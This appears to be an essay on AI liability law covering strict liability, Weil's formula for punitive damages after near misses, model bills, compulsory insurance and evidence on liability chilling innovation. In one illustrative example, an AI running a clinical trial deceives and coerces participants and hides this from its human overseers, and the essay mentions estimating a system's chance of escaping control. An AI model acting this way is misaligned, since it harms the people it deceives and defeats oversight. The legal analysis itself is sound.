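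Ramakrishnan sees other obstacles. Courts usually apply this rule to people who use dangerous things rather than people who sell them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to apply it to a gun manufacturer because the danger came from misuse. It will also become harder to call the activity uncommon as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. A legislature could override both objections, but someone would still have to decide which abilities count. An AI that can attack a power grid by itself seems an easy case, but one that finds flaws in complicated software is harder. Ramakrishnan thinks any line between them would depend on how much harm each is likely to do.

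*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. But in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Weil doesn't expect them to do so by default either, although he considers it a modest extension of existing doctrine. A developer planning a release today should therefore assume that a court will judge whether it took reasonable care.

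### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability would not make a developer any more able to pay $1 trillion, so Weil proposes that courts charge for catastrophes in advance, when a smaller accident leads to damages the developer can afford. If a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen.

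Weil illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

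Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **N** is the expected loss from disasters too large for the developer to pay for.
- **CP ÷ CT** is the plaintiff's compensation as a share of all the harm the developer could be expected to cause and pay for.
- **EP ÷ EA** compares how closely this plaintiff's kind of injury is connected to the larger danger with the average for all such injuries.

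In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each participant's share is one hundredth. If all the injuries are equally connected to the larger danger, the last term is 1 and the award is $20 million.

The last term, E, is meant to encourage precautions that also make a catastrophe less likely. If halving the risk of an injury would also halve the risk of a catastrophe, E for that injury is 1. If it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by only 10%, E is 0.2. A plaintiff whose injury had an E of 0.2 when the average was 0.8 would get a quarter of the usual award.

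N is the hardest quantity to estimate. Weil suggests that specialists list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe, then test how likely it was to be capable of each and, if capable, how likely it was to act. Suppose they find a 10% chance that the trial system could have escaped human control and a 2% chance that it would have tried if it could. Multiplying these gives the 0.2% in his example. Adding the probabilities for all the listed ways gives a minimum, because the specialists may have missed some.

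This is the estimate the legislature declined to make, and the award is directly proportional to it. If the engineer and the critic testified about the clinical trial, each participant would receive $10,000 in punitive damages under the engineer's estimate of one in a million, or $100 million under the critic's estimate of one in a hundred. As in a negligence case, jurors would have to base their estimate on what a reasonable company could have known at the time. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure and would let jurors choose any estimate a reasonable person could have reached.

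He also says that juries need not be accurate, since developers will respond to the average award they expect. That works only if juries' errors roughly cancel out. The experiments on hindsight and on small risks of very large losses suggest that awards would instead tend to be too high.

Punitive damages could also be too low, because the award in Weil's example works as a deterrent only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the system had a 10% chance of causing the clinical-trial injuries, a $2 billion award would cost the developer only $200 million on average, a tenth of the danger it created. Using the expected harm of $1 million for CT, as the formula's definition implies, corrects this by raising the total award to $20 billion. But the jury then needs a second probability, for the smaller accident, and the award may be more than the developer can pay.

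When someone dies, relatives can usually sue for their own losses, but in almost every American state nobody can recover what the life was worth to the person who died. Weil points out that a quick and painless human extinction would therefore produce zero damages, because nobody would be left to suffer a loss. He doubts that a court would take this logic that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

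### Constitutional limits and accidents that never reach court

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a merely careless developer has not shown. State legislatures could remove that requirement, but not the US Constitution's limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The participants in Weil's example would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. At nine times, the punitive damages for all 100 participants would total $90 million, which corresponds to a catastrophe risk of 0.009% instead of 0.2%.

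Weil notes that some precedents allow higher multiples. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) probably helps him most. In that case the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the imagined $1 trillion would have fallen on people other than the plaintiff.

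He replies that a statute would warn companies about such awards in advance, which might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice. It probably wouldn't answer the constitutional objection in *Philip Morris*. A legislature could try to avoid that objection by calling the payment a civil penalty for creating a catastrophic risk and letting the state collect it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* already discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund.

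Critics also worry that developers would prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula partly prevents this. If a developer halves the number of small accidents but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, its total punitive damages stay the same and are shared among fewer plaintiffs. But if it eliminates small accidents, nobody can sue and it pays nothing for the risk of catastrophe, a failure mode that Weil says worries him.

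Weil also acknowledges the political obstacles. Law professors proposed decades ago that punitive damages should make up for wrongs that escape punishment, but courts have not adopted the idea. When legislatures reform liability law, they nearly always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes that a future alarm about AI will put bans and moratoria on the agenda, and that making developers pay for the risks they create will then look moderate.

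### Model bills and product liability

Several bills and directives would move away from ordinary negligence, but most would still have a court judge something close to care.

| Law or proposal | What the victim has to prove | Must a court judge the developer's care? |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (US model bill) | A frontier model caused catastrophic harm | No |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (US model bill) | A defective model caused harm | Yes, as part of deciding whether the model was defective |
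| AI LEAD Act (US Senate bill) | A defect, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about the product caused harm | Usually, or something close to it |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | A defective product caused harm | Not directly |
| AI Liability Directive (EU, withdrawn) | The defendant was at fault | Yes |

The strictest is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislators published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. It declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, so no judge has to decide whether it is. Developers would be liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The grid case would qualify because of the blackout, although only 60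 people died.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which explains the bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies control the evidence. This is a good reason for strict liability, but the bill does little about judgment-proof developers. It applies mainly to the disasters that are hardest to pay for, and it neither requires insurance nor provides punitive damages for near misses.

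The bill counts deaths over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so a company could be strictly liable if its chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year but would face an ordinary lawsuit if they caused 99. For models with published weights, the bill covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years of release, so a court would still have to decide what the developer could have foreseen. That clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines, so anyone adapting the text would need to define it.

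The Future of Life Institute (2024) had also proposed a middle tier in its recommendations to the Senate. Courts would presume that developers of somewhat less advanced systems had been negligent unless the developers could show otherwise. The ARCH Act leaves this tier out. Such a presumption would help victims obtain evidence, because a developer would have to produce its records to rebut it.

In the United States, product liability is strict mainly for manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its design. Weil thinks AI cases will rarely involve such a defect, an example of which would be shipping a model with the wrong weights. He expects most to concern the design itself, and in those cases courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* makes the overlap with reasonable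 care explicit by having courts consider whether the developer's safety protocols and testing were reasonable. It also requires developers to keep test results and other safety records for six years. If the records are missing, the court can assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, victims could sue the company that used an AI system if its developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would help someone injured by a failed start-up's product, but it would help much less after a catastrophe, because a hospital or bank that used the model is also unlikely to have billions of dollars to pay in damages.

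The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and holds manufacturers liable if a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.

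A European court applying the directive does not ask whether the developer was careful. In most member states, though, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could bring the engineer and the critic back to court to argue about whether the defect was discoverable, rather than whether the developer took reasonable care. The directive also compensates only people, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury and damage to private property, so a business that lost money in a blackout could not use it.

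The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend on each country's law.

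### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. In one version, a regulator estimates the worst harm a model could do and sets the amount of cover. The developer can then release the model only if an insurer will sell it a policy or its investors provide enough money to cover the loss. Weil intends this requirement partly for developers that underrate the danger, since an insurer that makes the same mistake will lose money.

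To set a premium, the insurer has to estimate the probability that the legislature avoided estimating. If the engineer's and critic's estimates are yearly probabilities, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover, before the insurer's costs and profit, is $10,000 a year using the engineer's estimate and $100 million using the critic's. An insurer that gave the two estimates equal weight would charge about $50 million a year. If it waived most of the premium for developers that installed the $20 million safeguard, they would have a good reason to install it.

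Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that requiring liability insurance tends to improve precautions when the insurer can observe them and weaken precautions when it can't. An insurer that can't tell whether the safeguard works has to charge every developer the same premium, so a fully insured developer saves $20 million by leaving it out. Shavell also warns that insurance requirements can keep companies with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

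For the largest disasters, insurance changes little. Weil says that policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. If the company with $50 billion bought that much insurance, it and its insurer would together have $60 billion at stake. Even if the insurer monitored the company perfectly, the safeguard would be worth buying for the two of them only above a probability of about 0.033%. The threshold is 0.04% for the company without insurance and 0.002% for society as a whole.

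### The nuclear precedent

Congress had a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover, although a government study that year estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage. Under the Price–Anderson Act, the government added $500 million and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. If the accident is serious enough, operators give up the defence that they were careful, so a court does not have to judge their care.

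No accident has caused losses large enough to reach the liability cap. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. Operators and insurers don't have to price the most extreme accidents, because the public bears the risk of losses above the cap.

Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. A cap makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but it weakens the incentive to prevent disasters.

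The shared fund is more promising. Under "shared residual liability", proposed in Lawfare, frontier companies would cover losses that the responsible company could not pay. If five developers each promised $20 billion towards a disaster caused by any of the others, victims could claim $80 billion more than the responsible company could pay, and each developer would have a reason to monitor its rivals. A careless company would still risk only its own assets, so its rivals would need some power to make it take precautions.

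### What insurers have done

Some insurers have tried to avoid AI risk. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

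Others have started selling cover. Armilla launched policies for AI errors in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, announced cover of up to $50 million for AI agents that pass its audits. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which would pay for at most 3% of the damage in the $10 billion accident. Insurers rarely publish prices for these policies, and a premium for chatbot mistakes would reveal little about the chance of a catastrophe anyway.

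Insurers can absorb one large loss more easily than thousands of related ones. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could pay a $400 million claim from one company using AI agents, but not the 1,000 or 10,000 claims that might follow from a single developer's mistake. Car insurers can pool their risks because one driver's crash does not make other drivers crash, whereas a flaw in a widely used model could affect all its users on the same day.

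If a legislature required developers to carry $10 billion of insurance and no insurer offered it, the requirement would in effect ban any developer that could not set aside $10 billion itself. The government could prevent this by insuring the losses that private companies won't, as Congress did for nuclear reactors, but it would then have to decide what to charge. The fair price for covering losses between $10 billion and $1 trillion would be $990,000 a year on the engineer's estimate and $9.9 billion a year on the critic's.

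## Judging whether liability slows development

A developer that had to pay a premium of $9.9 billion a year would probably stop releasing models. One that only feared lawsuits might release fewer models, stop publishing weights or move to another state. Opponents of AI liability call this a chilling effect. Liability would almost certainly have some of this effect, because it works by making risky activities more expensive. The dispute is about how much useful work developers would give up along with the dangerous work.

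### What counts as a chilling effect

To test the objection, someone has to name the activity that falls, such as open-weight releases, and estimate how far it falls compared with what would have happened otherwise. They also have to work out whether the lost activity was worth its risk:

Cost of the chill = benefits lost − expected harm avoided

If the answer is negative, the law has done its job.

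Suppose a developer cancels a release because it fears a lawsuit. The release would have brought $60 million in benefits to the company and its users, but it carried some chance of the $10 billion accident. If the engineer's estimate of one in a million is right, the expected harm was only $10,000, so the cancellation cost society almost $60 million. If the critic's estimate of one in a hundred is right, the expected harm was $100 million, so society gained $40 million. The cancellation benefits society only if the probability of the accident is above 0.6%.

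Counting cancelled releases can't settle the objection, because people who disagree about the risk will disagree about whether each cancellation was a loss. Test results for the cancelled models would help. The law is probably stopping dangerous releases if companies mostly cancel models that performed worryingly in tests, but deterring safe ones if they cancel just as many that tested well.

### What opponents of SB 1047 predicted

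Critics predicted that SB 1047 would harm start-ups, end open-weight release and drive companies out of California. Brookings pointed out that the warnings about small developers overlooked the bill's cost thresholds of $100 million for training a model and $10 million for fine-tuning one. The bill originally counted only computing power. Legislators added the cost threshold so that the law would not reach small companies as computing became cheaper.

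The thresholds are a good answer to the claim that start-ups would have had to comply, but start-ups could still have lost access to the large models they build on. A developer that feared liability for what a start-up's customers might do could have raised its prices or refused to sell. SB 1047 might even have made refusal more likely, because it voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability to users, so the developer could not have asked the start-up to cover its losses.

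Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford AI researcher, predicted that the bill would kill open-source AI because it required developers to be able to shut down their models, and they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Brookings thought the bill's wording was ambiguous at the time. An amendment in June 2024 had limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but another phrase still covered any large model. Legislators fixed that phrase in the final version. A jury could still have found it careless to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but Brookings points out that existing tort law may allow the same verdict. The bill's effect would have been only the liability it added to existing law.

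OpenAI was among those who predicted that companies would leave. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. If he was right, a developer could have avoided the law only by giving up its Californian customers, which few would do. The law would have been harder to enforce against a group that published model weights from abroad and sold nothing.

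The statements Brookings quotes are interpretations of the bill, some of them wrong, and include no estimate of how many start-ups or open models would disappear. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could check the statements against what companies did.

Companies' behaviour under SB 53, the disclosure law that replaced SB 1047, is only weak evidence of whether liability slows development. *SB 53*, a commentary from Wharton's AI lab, warns that California could become less competitive if companies moved away to avoid the law. It also reports that the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI firms, so companies that left would be giving up unusually good access to staff and investors. If they stay, that will show that they can live with publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, but it will reveal little about the effect of liability, because SB 53 has no general duty of care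 and ordinary negligence law applied both before and after it.

If a company leaves, its reasons will be hard to identify. Wharton counts more than 100 AI laws passed by 38 states in a single year, and companies also move for taxes, electricity and staff. The law may help most by providing a baseline, since developers must publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. Researchers could use these reports to compare releases before and after any later liability law.

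### Studies in which liability encouraged invention

Research on other industries does not support a general rule that liability stops innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturing companies with different liability costs. At the average level of cost, liability increased research spending as a share of sales by 15%. At very high levels, it reduced that share. Liability was more closely linked to research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to design safer products.

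The study compared large US companies at one point in time in the 1980s, so it's hard to tell cause from effect. Companies that do more research may launch more new products, injure more people in unexpected ways and therefore pay more for insurance. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) accepted that causality was difficult to sort out, and he had become more pessimistic about product liability. He argued that courts dislike new technologies, citing higher liability costs relative to sales in industries with rapid technological change.

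He also tested this on state judges by asking which of two drugs a pharmaceutical company should sell. The old drug had a well-known 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a patient. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one, explaining that companies get less blame for familiar hazards. Their choice would cause about three extra deaths per million patients. An AI developer might similarly keep selling an old model with known faults because it feared a jury's reaction to a safer model with less certain risks.

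*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) has better evidence on cause and effect because it studies states that changed their laws. Between 1985 and 2005, some states capped the damages that injured people could receive for losses such as pain and suffering. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Galasso and Luo report that these caps, which reduced doctors' liability, also reduced patenting of medical instruments by about 14%.

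Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make injuries less likely, and inventors respond to that demand. Consistent with this, the caps had much larger effects in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and little effect in dentistry. They had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments, which doctors don't buy. The caps also didn't seem to change the number of inventions of the highest quality, so the 14% may overstate what patients lost.

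Fewer patents do not necessarily mean less safety. Viscusi cites research by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked caps on damages and other limits on liability to 24,000 fewer deaths from accidents other than road accidents between 1981 and 2000. The findings on patents and deaths could both be right if the limits made existing medicines and safety equipment cheaper but weakened demand for new ones.

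### When suppliers left the market

The clearest example of liability harming innovation began with Vitek, a company that made the leading American jaw-joint implant in the 1980s. The implants started to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant.

DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over jaw implants made with its material and won every one that went to trial. Its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million, although the company had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from selling material for these implants. It stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, including implants unrelated to the jaw, and other large suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because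 they feared lawsuits.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because they had their own safety problems. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the shortage of materials contributed to the decline and that patients' distrust of implants alone does not explain it.

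A simple model in the same study shows why a supplier might leave instead of charging more. Suppose the most that customers will pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the material costs nothing to make. Without liability, the supplier maximizes profit by charging 50 cents, and half the customers buy. If expected legal costs are 40 cents per sale, it charges 70 cents and 30% buy. If they reach $1 per sale, the supplier can't profit at any price customers will pay. DuPont's revenue from implants was so small that it had little reason to stay.

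In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers that did not design or make the implants. Implant patenting recovered four or five years later but never made up for the lost years, so companies had probably abandoned inventions rather than just postponed them. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. They do not subtract the benefit of any injuries that patients avoided, which would be needed to calculate the net cost.

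Companies may also abandon a product they make themselves. Viscusi gives the example of G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over the Copper-7, a contraceptive device. Annual sales were only $11 million, and the company withdrew the device.

Lawsuits against manufacturers usually do less lasting damage than the implant case did. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major litigation lasted about seven years on average, and during it defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Their rivals in that category slowed down less. The defendants did not slow down in other categories or patent less, and they soon returned to normal after the litigation ended. The devices they introduced during and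 after the litigation were also safer.

Liability can delay safer products. Plaintiffs can sometimes use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit. An AI developer could delay a safer model for the same reason. California's usual rule against using later repairs to prove negligence reduces this problem, so a drafter should keep it.

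The studies' findings are more consistent than they first appear. Doctors facing malpractice claims could buy safer devices, and device makers could design them. DuPont, which supplied material for Vitek's implants, could reduce the danger only by refusing to supply it. Liability seems to encourage safer innovation when it falls on someone who can reduce the danger and earns enough from the product to make that worthwhile. Otherwise, the cheapest precaution is to leave the market.

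### Small aircraft and childhood vaccines

Congress also limited liability to help the makers of small aircraft and childhood vaccines. American manufacturers shipped 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. That year Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000.

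Even after the recovery, shipments were only 16% of the 1978 figure. The experts GAO consulted thought the new law had contributed most to the recovery, but they also credited a strong economy and the growth of shared ownership. They blamed the earlier collapse partly on recessions, the high cost of flying and declining interest in flying. The average price of a new piston-engined plane still rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999.

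The law also unexpectedly made flying safer. When an aircraft turned 18, its design stayed the same, but its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) found that owners then flew less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The final version of the study estimated that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

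Vaccine manufacturers were also leaving the market. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026) reports that their number fell from 26 to 17 between 1967 and 1980, and attributes the decline to regulatory costs and poor returns as well as fear of lawsuits. By 1986 the United States had only one maker each of polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Congress then set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines. In return, it protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over injuries they could not have avoided.

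*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) compared four vaccines covered by the law with others that were not, using data from 1980 to 1995. Production of each covered vaccine rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to the others. The law had no statistically significant effect on the number of clinical trials, the study's measure of innovation. When Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, started paying for certain vaccines, their production rose by up to 20 million doses a year and companies ran about three more trials of each. Protection from lawsuits helped keep existing vaccines available, but paying for vaccines did much more to encourage new ones.

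### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

A frontier developer designs its own model, so it can reduce the danger much more than DuPont could, by testing the model, adding safeguards and monitoring its use. It also has much more revenue to protect. For a developer earning $10 billion a year, spending $40 million a year on lawsuits would take only 0.4% of revenue, while Searle's legal costs were about 14% of Copper-7 sales. For models that companies sell through their own servers, the evidence therefore suggests that liability would lead to more spending on safety and some delays, not a general withdrawal.

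Some customers could still lose access. A developer that earns little from small biology companies and fears that one of them would misuse its model could stop selling to them and keep its larger markets, as DuPont did. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this might happen, because harms are hard to predict and many companies that build on other firms' technology are start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the business customer responsible for changes that only it controls, while leaving the developer responsible for the model.

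The objection that liability chills development has the most support in the case of open-weight models. A developer that gives away a model may earn nothing from a download but still face a lawsuit over what someone does with it. It also can't monitor users or recall a copy after discovering a flaw. DuPont was in a similar position with its five cents of material, and the cheapest response is not to publish. The loss could be large, since researchers and small companies depend on free models. But the inability to monitor users or recall copies also makes a dangerous open model particularly hard to control, so preventing some of these releases is part of the law's purpose. Legislators could protect other releases by stating that publishing weights is not careless when tests of the model without safeguards show little potential for catastrophic harm.

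The aircraft result is a poor argument for protecting AI developers. Pilots became more careful when they lost the right to sue, but people who depend on a power grid can do little to prevent an AI-assisted attack on it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the case for product liability is weak for many products because companies already lose sales if their products are dangerous. They rightly discuss liability to strangers separately. A bank may switch to another model if its own makes costly mistakes, but the families of people killed in a blackout can't respond this way because they aren't the developer's customers.

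The 18-year limit on aircraft lawsuits may be more useful. Manufacturers had faced claims over planes they built decades earlier, and an open-weight developer could face claims over old copies of its model for just as long. A time limit would make its liability more predictable. The limit would need to be long enough for people to discover criminal use of the model, and it should not protect a developer that hid a known danger.

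Every study described here concerns products that injured people often enough to produce lawsuits, insurance prices and statistics. Before the first AI catastrophe, developers would be responding to a liability that no court had yet imposed, and those that thought a catastrophe almost impossible might ignore that liability. After a catastrophe, thousands of victims might sue at once. The effect on development could therefore be small for years and then suddenly very large, as it was for implant suppliers after Vitek's bankruptcy. Only a few companies build frontier models, so if one stopped releasing them, the loss would matter more than that of one device maker.

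### What to measure after a law takes effect

A legislature that passes a liability law should start collecting data before the law takes effect. Otherwise, critics and supporters will disagree about whether the law caused developers to cancel models, and there will be no earlier data to check against. Trends in California would also need a comparison, such as models just below the cost threshold or developers in places without a similar law.

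| Indicator | Would support the objection | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled or delayed releases | Developers hold back models that tested well | They mainly hold back models with worrying results, or release them later with better safeguards |
| Training costs | Many new models cost just under $100 million | Costs do not cluster below the threshold |
| Open-weight releases | Developers stop publishing harmless models too | They stop publishing only models that give real help to attackers |
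| Access for start-ups, hospitals and laboratories | Developers refuse more customers or raise prices faster than elsewhere | Access and prices follow the same trend as elsewhere |
| Location of staff and new companies | Jobs and start-ups leave faster than in comparable industries | Companies change their registered address but keep their staff in the state |
| Spending on safety and on lawyers | Legal costs rise and safety research does not | Safety research grows and customers buy more safety tools |

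The first row matters most because it separates safe releases from dangerous ones. It is also the hardest to observe, since companies rarely announce cancelled models. The law could require developers to report these cancellations confidentially, with the test results and reasons, to an agency that publishes only totals. Developers might blame the law for commercial failures, so the agency would need to see documents from the time of the decision.

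It would also need several years of data. Suppose developers normally release ten covered models a year and a liability law cuts this by 36%, as much as implant patenting fell, to an average of between six and seven. Without the law, if releases were independent of one another, chance alone would still produce six or fewer in about one year out of eight. Over four years, the expected total would be 40 without the effect and about 26 with it, and chance alone would produce a total of 26 or fewer only about one time in a hundred. A legislator who judged the law after its first year could easily blame it for a fall that would have happened anyway, or miss a real effect.
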